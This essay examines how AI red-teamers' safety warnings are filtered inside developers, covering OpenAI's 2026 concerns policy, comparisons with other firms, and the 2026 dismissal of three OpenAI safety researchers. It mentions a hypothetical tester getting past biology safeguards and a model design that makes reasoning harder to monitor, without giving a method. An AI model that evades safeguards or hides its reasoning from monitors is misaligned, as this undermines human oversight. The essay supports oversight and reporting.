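| An executive blocks the warning, but the line is independent | 50% |
| An executive blocks the warning and controls the line | 0% |

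A direct line to an executive still helps if that executive is merely busy, because the warning can skip the lower levels. It doesn't help if the executive wants to stop the warning and controls both the direct line and the usual route through managers. A company that advertises a reporting line should therefore say who reads the messages first.

The four people's decisions won't be independent. If they all judged warnings identically, any warning that convinced the team leader would convince the others, and 80% would reach the board. But people at every level will probably pass on a smaller share of warnings that threaten a launch. If each person passed on only 60% of those, 13% would reach the board.

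### The tester's decision

The tester first has to decide whether to speak. Suppose she thinks that going over the programme manager's head has a 10% chance of changing the release decision and a 20% chance of getting her removed. These numbers are invented too, and how often companies really retaliate is a separate question. If she values the change at V and the loss from removal at L, speaking up is worthwhile when 0.1 × V is greater than 0.2 × L, which means she must value the change at more than twice the loss.

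The company can improve these odds by halving the risk of removal to 10% or by doubling the chance that a warning changes the decision. In either case, she only has to value the change more than the loss to have reason to speak. Many policies concentrate on protecting testers, but a tester who has seen a company act on earlier warnings has as much reason to speak as one whose risk of removal has halved.

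Her calculation can also lead her to stay silent when speaking up would be best for everyone else. If she is removed, she alone bears the consequences, while the benefit of stopping a dangerous release goes mostly to strangers. If several colleagues know about the same problem, each may wait for another to take the risk. Fear may also lead her to overestimate the danger of speaking up. Milliken and colleagues cite research suggesting that frightened people recall information that fits their fear.

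The sum leaves out some effects that could matter more than those it includes. A tester who loses access can't find the next flaw, and her removal may damage her credibility, as it probably did for Labenz. But if she stays silent, she may have to live with having known about a danger that later hurt someone.

### Why companies filter warnings

Some of this loss is useful, because a director who acted on every report would make some bad decisions. Red-teamers make mistakes, several may report the same trick, and few can see everything the company is doing about a problem. Even Labenz later viewed OpenAI's safety work more favorably than he had while on the red team.

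A safety team that filters testers' warnings would save a director most of the time needed to read them, at the risk of losing a serious one. As an invented example, suppose testers send in 200 warnings about a model, of which 10 describe a serious problem. A director who spent 10 minutes on each would need more than 33 hours. If the safety team forwarded 90% of the serious warnings and 10% of the rest, the director would receive 28 and could read them in under five hours, but would miss one of the 10 serious warnings.

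That trade-off may be worthwhile if the lost warning is a random one, but not if the team tends to drop warnings that would delay the launch, and the incentives described above encourage this. Staff can remove duplicates and add context without softening what remains. For example, they can merge ten reports of one trick into a single entry that gives the number of testers who found it, and put a note about a new safeguard beside the tester's words instead of replacing them. The board should decide how strict the filter is, because the people whose work is being examined shouldn't set it alone.

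### The rift reported in November 2026

The New Voice of Ukraine, citing an Axios story of 24 November, described a "rift" between researchers and management at OpenAI and Anthropic over the safety of unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Employees with direct knowledge feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

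The disagreement isn't simply between researchers and managers. Some of Mills's sources thought technical work could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development. Anthropic's alignment lead, who helps run its safety research, had written that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

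Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the employees were anonymous and that the story included no response from executives to the specific charge about profits. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had also said on 18 November that it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its internal safety standards. Executives had therefore acted on at least some bad news.

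Outsiders can't tell from Mills's account whether warnings got lost on the way up or whether executives heard them and disagreed. The second explanation is more likely for the general worry about control, since the people at the top have publicly expressed it themselves. A specific finding about one model could still have failed to reach them. To find out, someone would have to compare what the testers wrote with what the executives and directors read, and neither company is known to have published such a comparison.

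The mistrust can discourage future warnings even if the executives did hear every past one. A quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had stayed silent because they thought speaking up would make no difference. Researchers who believe their executives have chosen profits over safety have the same reason not to send the next warning. A company could reduce the risk of such silence by telling researchers what it did with their last warning.

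## Reporting a concern inside the company when the normal route fails

The hypothetical microbiologist who got past an OpenAI model's biology safeguards has now seen the safety team's draft Safeguards Report. It describes the new filter but leaves out her advice against releasing the model. She has asked twice for a correction and nobody has answered. The release is two weeks away. She can still use the company's internal reporting channel.

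When the normal route fails, how well an internal report works depends heavily on the company's written policy. At OpenAI, this is the Raising Concerns Policy, published on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports people who report problems at AI companies, calls it the most comprehensive policy that any leading AI developer has made public (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

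### Who can use the policy

OpenAI's policy applies to employees, agents, interns, the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". The microbiologist, whom OpenAI pays by the hour, clearly fits. The policy doesn't mention unpaid red-teamers, but they probably qualify too, because testing a model at OpenAI's request is a service and the definition doesn't require payment. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI also said it protects research collaborators and academic partners.

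OpenAI's policy mentions volunteers only in its appendix on the European Union, and only where EU law protects them. An unpaid tester elsewhere should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that the policy covers her. Labenz, who was unpaid, would have a better claim under the present wording than under the October 2024 version, which covered only officers, employees and extended workers (OpenAI, 2024).

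The policy probably doesn't cover someone who finds a flaw as an ordinary user, but companies have other channels for these people. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an email address for safety issues, a form for security flaws and a programme that rewards people for finding them. These channels are better suited to reporting findings than to raising concerns.

The policy forbids retaliation, which OpenAI defines as any adverse action taken because someone raised a concern in good faith. Most of its examples are about employment, such as dismissal and demotion. Removing a tester from a project would fit the definition, but testers would be safer if OpenAI also listed loss of access as an example.

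### The footnote for contractors

Under a footnote in the policy, the extended workforce must report concerns to their primary employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. For contractors, that could mean reporting to the agency that employs them.

The footnote is in the policy's section on misconduct. The section on AI safety concerns has no such rule, and OpenAI writes elsewhere in the policy that people can take a safety concern to its Compliance team "at any time". This most naturally means that a contractor with a safety concern can skip the agency.

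Some cases fall under both parts, though, because OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Suppose an agency team leader tells contractors to mark dangerous answers as safe so they meet their quota. If no OpenAI employee is involved, then under the footnote the report would go to the agency whose team leader gave the order. But wrongly marked answers could also weaken the model's safeguards, so a contractor can report the same facts directly to OpenAI as a safety concern. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding to the footnote that it doesn't apply to safety concerns.

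### Misconduct or a safety concern?

The microbiologist has to choose a category, because OpenAI handles the two kinds of report quite differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Someone deliberately breaks a safety policy | The company's safeguards or launch process have a gap |
| Where to report it | A manager or OpenAI contact, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the anonymous Integrity Line | Normal discussions first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
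| What OpenAI does | Investigates whether someone broke a law or policy | Reviews whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
| Later news | Normally an update within 30 days | Word when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Possible route to the board | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

Her case belongs in the right-hand column because she has no evidence that anyone left out her advice deliberately, and OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include gaps in red-teaming and launch processes. If she had such evidence, she could file both kinds of report. She wouldn't need proof, since OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred. But the safety team would find it easier to argue about an accusation she can't support than about the filter.

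The category for safety concerns is the biggest improvement on the 2024 policy, which covered AI safety only where someone might have broken a law or company policy. OpenAI sent concerns about launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them, so the microbiologist's complaint could have gone to the people who had ignored her.

### Choosing the recipient

OpenAI prefers people to discuss safety concerns through normal channels because the details are often hard for an outsider to judge. The microbiologist has already tried those channels, so she should go to Compliance. Compliance can consult experts and then pass her report to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also close the matter if it finds that the appropriate people took part in the decision. The policy has no rule for when a report must reach the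 directors.

It also gives no address for the committee, although OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that people can submit reports to a board member or board committee. The microbiologist could quote that answer to Compliance and ask for the address. If the company can't supply one, she will know that her report will reach the directors only if Compliance forwards it.

She must also decide whether to give her name. Through the Integrity Line, Compliance can ask an anonymous reporter questions without learning who she is, and OpenAI says it can't use the line's technical data to identify her. But the prompts in her report could identify her, especially if only two or three people on the project know how to grow pathogens. She could leave them out and describe only how the team handled the finding, though Compliance would then find it harder to check her claims.

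OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited its personnel from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the line. The 2026 version promises to respect anonymity but has no equivalent ban. A signed report is probably the better choice for the microbiologist, who has already complained twice under her own name. It creates a dated record that she raised the concern, which could help her if the company later removes her.

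AIWI recommends speaking to an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious. It also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, which advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, particularly those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. AIWI cites research finding that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally.

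That figure can't show how risky internal reporting is, because most people report internally first. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, three quarters of award recipients in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first raised the issue at work. So we would expect most retaliation cases to involve internal reports even if these were no more dangerous than external ones. It is still sensible for a tester to get legal advice first, because a lawyer can check her contract for terms she might break by accident.

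Testers who want a technical opinion can also use Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Labenz could have used something like this in 2022, although he might have struggled to explain how strong GPT-4 was without describing the model.

### Writing the report

Compliance checks whether the right people have enough information, so the microbiologist's report should name the decision, the person who will make it and the information that person lacks. She doesn't have to prove that the release would be a disaster.

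Her report might read:

> I am raising an AI safety concern about the release planned for 14 May. My method for getting the model to help with a dangerous pathogen worked in 14 of 20 attempts. With the new filter it worked in 1 of 20, but 20 attempts are too few to show that the remaining rate is low. The draft Safeguards Report gives the rate as 5% and omits both the number of attempts and my advice against releasing this version. Please tell me by 4 May whether the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive have received my original record. If they have not, please send it to them and to the Safety and Security Committee before the release decision.

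The request is small enough that an official who doubts her judgement about biology can still agree to it.

She should attach her original record and the two unanswered emails. It is better to leave out even justified grievances about the programme, such as late payment or rude colleagues, because compliance might pass these to HR and treat the whole report as a workplace dispute.

She should put the release date in the subject line and explain that an answer after that date would come too late to affect the decision. The date is essential because OpenAI has set no deadline for reviewing safety concerns, and even the 30 days it allows for an update on misconduct reports would end after the release.

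### Keeping a lawful record

A tester will need to remember what she reported and when, but copying the evidence to her own computer could get her into trouble. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include taking its documents outside its IT system unless the law protects this, using communication channels it hasn't approved, and disclosing confidential information to third parties. OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets when it announced the policy. OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information.

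A safer approach is for the tester to leave the evidence in the company's systems and keep a separate list of events at home. The list can contain the date of each report, the name of the recipient, the reference number and a neutral description such as "asked for correction to safety report". It shouldn't contain prompts, model outputs or the name of an unreleased model. Even this list may include facts that her agreement with the company treats as confidential, so she should show the agreement to a lawyer before starting the list.

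If OpenAI removes her from the project, she may also lose her account and with it the messages that show what she reported. She can ask Compliance to confirm in its reply that it has stored her report and attachments. A later investigator would then know where to look, and she wouldn't have to take anything with her. She should keep her own contract and any written permission to speak to an adviser, if the terms allow it.

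Testers shouldn't investigate their colleagues. In 2024, OpenAI asked people not to carry out their own reviews. The 2026 policy doesn't include that request, but improper access to systems still counts as misconduct. If the microbiologist thinks that other red-teamers' objections have also gone missing, she should ask Compliance to check rather than look through their files herself.

### Following up and appealing

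The microbiologist should ask for confirmation of receipt when she submits the report. If she hears nothing within two business days, she can write again and copy her contact at OpenAI. Under the policy, managers should escalate concerns promptly, so copying the contact gives a second person a duty to act.

Compliance may refuse to tell her what executives discussed, and it may have good reasons. She should ask questions it can answer without revealing anything confidential, such as whether the Safety Advisory Group received the record, whether the Safety and Security Committee did, and whether anyone has changed the passage in the Safeguards Report. Learning that the Safety Advisory Group received the record would settle much of her concern, even if the company releases the model anyway.

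If Compliance closes the case and the safety tester disagrees, she has no formal appeal. AIWI criticised this, along with the lack of a direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for people who dispute an outcome. OpenAI fairly warns in the policy that not everyone who reports a concern will be fully satisfied with the outcome, but a second reviewer could still check whether the first understood the problem.

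She can send a new report if she has new evidence, such as the results of another hundred attempts against the filter. If someone hid her record from the reviewers or punished her for reporting, she can report that as misconduct, which leads to a formal investigation and may involve the Audit Committee. If she finds an address for the Safety and Security Committee, she can also write to it after checking that her agreement lets her share the details with directors. The policy allows her to go to a government authority at any time without telling OpenAI.

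Thirty to 45 days after closing some kinds of misconduct case, OpenAI may check whether the reporter has suffered retaliation. It doesn't promise such a check to people who raise safety concerns. The check could also come too early for red-teamers who stop receiving invitations, because they may need longer than 45 days to notice.

### What other developers publish

The policy Anthropic has published covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers other misconduct. To know which rules applied, the microbiologist would first have to work out whether leaving out a tester's advice breaks the scaling policy. An update in early 2026 added a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches, which would help with this question.

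According to AIWI, the first published version sent reports to the responsible scaling officer. That was awkward because the same officer helped make deployment decisions. The 2026 update added more reporting channels. AIWI thought the first version also let research partners and evaluation organisations make reports, which would be valuable to an external evaluator such as METR.

Google, Meta and xAI publish less, so the table relies largely on what they told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 and in its later survey. Meta was still writing its rules for AI risks in mid-2026.

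| Policy | Who is covered | What is covered | Who receives reports | Independence from the legal department | Deadlines | Published statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Officers, employees, extended workers | Breaches of law or policy; other concerns go to the responsible team | Managers, HR, Legal, anonymous line | Low, since Legal had a central role | None | None |
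| OpenAI, January 2026 | Also agents, interns and anyone else providing services | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Compliance or an anonymous line for safety; also managers, HR, Legal and Security for misconduct | Compliance leads, but its own reporting line is unclear | Two business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Employees and directors; apparently some outside partners | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Originally the responsible scaling officer; more channels since | Originally led by the scaling officer; present arrangement unclear | None known | None |
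| Google | Employees and extended workforce | Breaches of law or its safety framework, and other safety concerns | Compliance, Legal, HR, an ethics officer, an outside party or the board | Several recipients outside Legal | 7 days to acknowledge, 30 to update, 90 to finish | None |
| Meta | Meta personnel | Breaches of its code; AI rules in preparation | For AI risks, a governance team and two AI executives | AI reports would go to executives | None known | None |
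| xAI, 2025 | Employees | Breaches of law | Managers, HR, general counsel | Low, since the general counsel is a recipient | None | None |

Google's stated deadlines are the best in the table. Google also said that people can escalate a report internally and to outside authorities if the company misses them. But its contractors can use fewer reporting channels than its employees. Under Meta's plan, every report about AI risk would go to its chief AI officer, among others. That could work well if he doesn't know about a problem, but badly if he caused it.

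The Future of Life Institute cites Microsoft, which isn't among the nine companies in the index, alongside Volkswagen and Siemens as a large company that is open about its reporting system. It notes that such openness includes publishing yearly statistics. None of the developers in the table publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them.

### How far to trust the ratings

AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the old one, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before AIWI sent its comments. AIWI praised the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. It also found that OpenAI hadn't made clear whether its promises against retaliation are legally enforceable beyond existing law, or how independent Compliance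 is from executives.

AIWI counted the deadlines as a general improvement, but under the policy they apply only to misconduct. A tester who relied on AIWI's summary might expect an answer to a safety concern within 30 days, though OpenAI never promised one.

The Future of Life Institute gave nine companies scores out of 10, based on 29 features of their policies. Anthropic came first with 5.7, followed by Google with 5.6, OpenAI with 5.4 and Meta with 4.7. xAI scored 1.0, and no other company scored more than 0.5. A company got zero for any feature on which the institute had no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy as much as a bad policy.

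The leaders' scores are too close to rank them reliably. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, although OpenAI's policy clearly describes it. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. Google got zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had told the institute that it does this.

Companies' own answers can also overstate the protections in their policies. OpenAI told the institute that it fully protects people who disclose concerns externally. The institute's question had mentioned journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators. But OpenAI's published policy generally protects only reports to public authorities. In the policy's EU appendix, OpenAI explains that the law may protect disclosures to the media in limited circumstances.

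xAI's answers changed considerably in a few months. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that investigations needed management's approval and that people couldn't report anonymously. Later that year it gave the opposite answer to both questions. It had also stopped listing safety concerns that break no law among the subjects it covered. Since the policy isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether xAI rewrote it or someone filled in the form differently.

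The policy scores from AIWI and the institute are based on documents and companies' answers, not on what happens to people who report concerns. The institute assesses companies' records separately, and the results can be very different from the policy scores. Meta scored reasonably well for its policy while it was enforcing a ban on a former director's criticism of the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Google came second for policy quality, but an evaluation of reporting systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands placed it among the bottom three, according to AIWI.

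Statistics would help to close this gap, so AIWI's campaign asks developers to publish their results as well as their policies. The most useful figures would include how many people withdrew a report, how many complained of retaliation and how many had left the company a year later. A large number of reports wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. But better-run companies may encourage more reports, so the study doesn't prove that reporting prevented the fines and lawsuits.

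AIWI's interviews suggest that many people at AI companies don't know about or understand their employers' reporting systems. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". AIWI probably hears more from people who distrust their employers, so its findings can't show how common this view is. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said an AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign. He declined to name the company.

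### Shane Jones, Microsoft and OpenAI

Even a good policy may not help a tester whose concern involves two companies. In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the image generator DALL-E 3 on his own initiative. OpenAI made the model, and Microsoft used it in its products. Jones believed he had found a way around its safeguards against violent and sexual images.

By his account, Jones reported the problem to Microsoft at the start of December, and Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself. He did so but didn't hear back. In mid-December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He says his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted him to delete the letter, and he did.

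Jones wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's own image generator. He said he had spent three months urging the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. He asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents.

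Both companies disputed his original finding. OpenAI said it had investigated promptly and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said the same about its own products. Microsoft added that a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI, and that the company had recommended he use its internal channels so it could test his claims before he went public.

If the companies' account is right, Jones's finding reached the people who could check it. But he evidently didn't get an answer that satisfied him, and he twice took the matter to people above them. His later complaint also concerned a decision that belonged to Microsoft, which could have restricted or withdrawn Copilot Designer whatever OpenAI did about DALL-E 3.

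OpenAI's current policy may not help someone in Jones's position. It encourages OpenAI's personnel to report misconduct by business partners, but has no section for a partner's employees who have concerns about OpenAI. Jones could argue that he was providing a service by testing the model, but OpenAI had not asked him to. Companies that share a model could solve this by agreeing that whichever one receives a concern must pass it to the other, get a written reply and answer the tester. The agreement should also name someone at each company who can take the concern to its board.

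## Judging whether a tester was removed for speaking up

Suppose the microbiologist reports her concern to OpenAI's Compliance team. Six weeks later, the programme staff end her access, saying she kept copies of her prompts at home. She suspects retaliation. If she is right, the copies are a pretext, a stated reason that isn't the real one. But she may have kept them, and the staff may also have wanted a reason to remove her.

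A useful test is whether OpenAI would also have removed a second tester who kept the same copies but never complained. If it would only have reminded him of the rules, her complaint made a difference. Nobody can know for certain what OpenAI would have done, but a few facts make it easier to guess.

### What to ask

Most people look at the timing first, which can mislead them if the tester complained often. Suppose that 90% of retaliatory dismissals come within a month of a complaint (an invented figure), and that before looking at the dates we think retaliation and an honest dismissal equally likely. If a tester has complained once in two years, an honest dismissal has only about a 4% chance of falling in the month after her complaint, so a dismissal in that month should make us about 96% confident that it was retaliation. If she complains every two months, an honest dismissal has a 50% chance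 of falling within a month after a complaint, and the same timing should make us only 64% confident.

The time between the company learning of the alleged breach and removing the tester is more revealing. If the staff knew about the microbiologist's copies in March and did nothing until she wrote to a director in June, they have to explain the delay.

The company should also have given its reason in writing, with enough detail for the tester to answer it, such as which document, date and rule were involved. If the company changes its reason after she rebuts it, that suggests a pretext. But a company that adds a breach it discovered later may be acting honestly, as long as the original reason still stands.

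The best evidence is usually how the company treated any colleagues who broke the same rule without raising a concern, or who raised similar concerns without breaking a rule. Comparing their treatment with the tester's helps show whether she was removed for breaking the rule or for speaking up. A tester rarely has the records to make this comparison, so she should ask whoever reviews her case to make it.

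When everyone ignores a rule, a company can cite it to remove almost anybody. So it matters whether the rule was written down, whether managers had tolerated or even authorised the conduct, and whether anyone had warned the tester.

It also matters who investigated. If the tester criticised an executive, an investigator who reports to that executive has a reason to find against the tester. Even a fair-minded decision-maker can go wrong by relying on a file that a hostile manager put together.

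Finally, someone independent of both the company and the tester should have reviewed the decision, with access to the confidential evidence and the tester's reply. Without such a review, outsiders have to choose between the company's account and the tester's. The company may be unable to publish its evidence, and the tester may never have seen it.

None of this works well for an external red-teamer whose invitations stop, because the company has given no reason and may not have made a decision that anyone can date. She can at least ask whether the company invited other people in her field to the latest project.

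### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026, the date The Free Press Journal gives. The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Two disputes over safety came before the dismissals. One was about monitorability, which is how easily people can follow what a model is doing and why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. Wang and leaders from several AI companies were co-authors. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs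 that could reason for longer while writing less down.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a member of OpenAI's board and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt. Unlike Labenz in 2022, Balesni was able to talk to a director as part of his normal work.

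The other dispute was about METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

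On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. Its security team questioned Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the security team thought Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the messages the three had exchanged with him on Signal. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

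Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential and says he never shares such information with reporters. All three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

### The reasons each side gives

The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons. The table combines what they told the Wall Street Journal with their public statements, which KJZZ and Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

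| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels with a third party | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property; he also used disappearing messages | He shared no intellectual property and removed sensitive details from what he sent |
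| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Korbak says he was told the reason for his removal only verbally, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. The three say none of them received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled.

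They published a four-page letter on 8 October. Cadena 3's *Investigadores de OpenAI despedidos rechazan acusaciones y advierten sobre un efecto paralizante* reported that it was addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a council that advises on OpenAI's mission. They denied being the source of The Information's story. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quoted them as writing that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If that is right, at least one director should be able to confirm part of their account.

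OpenAI answered the next day in a public statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduced. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had also uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. OpenAI denied retaliation, saying, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." It said it had championed the three researchers' voices, remained committed to outside assessors, and agreed with the researchers about monitorability.

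OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" by the three. It told NPR that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the other violations were.

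Wang wrote that she and the others were hearing that people inside OpenAI were "being told vague rumors" to discredit them. This is second-hand, and she didn't say who was spreading the rumours or what they were. OpenAI's statement of 9 October doesn't address the claim. But the company itself referred publicly to a further breach by the three without describing it, which invited speculation they had no way to answer.

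| Subject | Agreed | Disputed | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak inquiry | OpenAI investigated the three over sensitive information | Whether they gave confidential information to anyone outside | What OpenAI thinks they disclosed, and to whom |
| Signal | Korbak used it with Greenblatt, and OpenAI hadn't approved it | Whether this justified dismissal | Whether other staff used it in the same way, and what happened to them |
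| Wang's email access | She could still open an executive's inbox | Whether she did anything wrong with the access | What the breach was, if the access itself was acceptable |
| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI made Korbak the contact for METR | Whether the three went beyond their mandates | What exactly OpenAI had authorised Balesni to discuss |
| Motive | All three had raised safety concerns | Whether this influenced the decision | Who decided, and when |

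### Applying the questions

The timing of the dismissals is weak evidence of whether the three were removed for speaking up. As thezvi notes, all three had recently expressed alarm in public. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A dismissal at almost any point that autumn would therefore have come soon after a warning. OpenAI had also tolerated their criticism until then, which is a point in its favour.

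The leak inquiry looks genuine. It followed a news story about a closely guarded design, and the investigators questioned people besides the three critics. If OpenAI had only wanted an excuse to remove those three, it would not have needed such a wide search. But OpenAI could still have punished people selectively after a genuine inquiry.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the dismissals look like a pretext because OpenAI dismissed all three people at the same moment but for different reasons. The inference isn't very strong, because an inquiry into several people may find different breaches, and a company worried about evidence might well hold the meetings at the same time so that nobody could warn the others. It is more troubling that the three say they have nothing in writing. OpenAI's general explanation has stayed the same since 1 October, but it is so broad that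 almost any breach would fit it.

The reason Wang says she was given is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to keep being "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If her account is complete, she made such a mistake and reported it immediately. So either OpenAI knows more about her conduct, or it was less forgiving than it claims.

Comparisons with colleagues could support either side. More than a thousand people at AI companies signed July's open letter, and OpenAI isn't known to have dismissed the other signatories on its staff. This suggests that signing the letter was not enough to get someone dismissed. The better comparison would be with employees who messaged outside researchers on Signal but had never criticised the company. OpenAI could report how many there were and how it dealt with them without naming anyone or revealing a secret.

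Some of the rules were clear. OpenAI's January policy on raising concerns already listed the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and anyone working on frontier models would know not to share the models' design. It is less clear what a researcher could tell an evaluator the company had asked him to help. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and Korbak wants other developers to write such rules too.

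OpenAI's own security investigators carried out the inquiry. Korbak says the company's head of safety told him he was no longer trusted, but it isn't public who made the decision, or whether that person had opposed him over METR's access. OpenAI hasn't announced an independent review.

The leak inquiry probably triggered the dismissals, but that doesn't rule out retaliation. The three employees were promoting discussion with outside safety researchers, and OpenAI apparently dismissed them partly for taking part in it. The two sides could therefore agree on every message the three sent and still disagree about why OpenAI dismissed them. It remains unclear whether OpenAI would have treated less outspoken employees the same way.

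A third possibility is that OpenAI made a mistake. Balesni wrote that part of him would rather believe in "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" than in a political motive, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Disappearing messages make this kind of mistake more likely, because people can't use deleted messages to show they are innocent.

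### The company's case for secrecy

A developer's model designs may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a few sentences describing the right idea may be enough to give one away, without any stolen files. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spies. The Free Press Journal reports that, a few weeks before the dismissals, a Saudi national was arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

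Anthropic similarly withholds model architecture from METR because of the risk of leaks. An employer can therefore be committed to outside evaluation and still treat unauthorised disclosure of a design as a serious offence.

Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. If a technique makes models stronger but harder to monitor, news of it may encourage other developers to copy it, so a researcher who leaked details as a warning could help spread it. Pachocki called The Information's story "confused", but he shared the worry that companies might race to build models nobody can monitor.

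Disappearing messages are a reasonable precaution against hackers, but they prevent an employer from checking what an employee sent. An employer that finds them during a leak inquiry doesn't have to assume the messages were innocent. It may also need to cut off access before it knows all the facts, because it can't take back leaked information. And if raising a concern protected someone from the ordinary consequences of a leak, companies would have a reason to keep safety staff away from sensitive work, which would leave them less able to spot dangers.

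These arguments justify an inquiry, and perhaps a quick suspension. They also explain why OpenAI can't publish everything. Even thezvi, who is generally critical of the company, accepts that it may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for its silence. But OpenAI could still give each of the three a private written explanation, or show the evidence to an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality.

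### What has happened since

By early December 2026, no board review of the dismissals had been announced, and none of the three was publicly known to have sued OpenAI or filed a formal complaint with a government agency. Their letter asked the company's safety bodies for policy changes, so even a full reply might not address whether the dismissals were fair.

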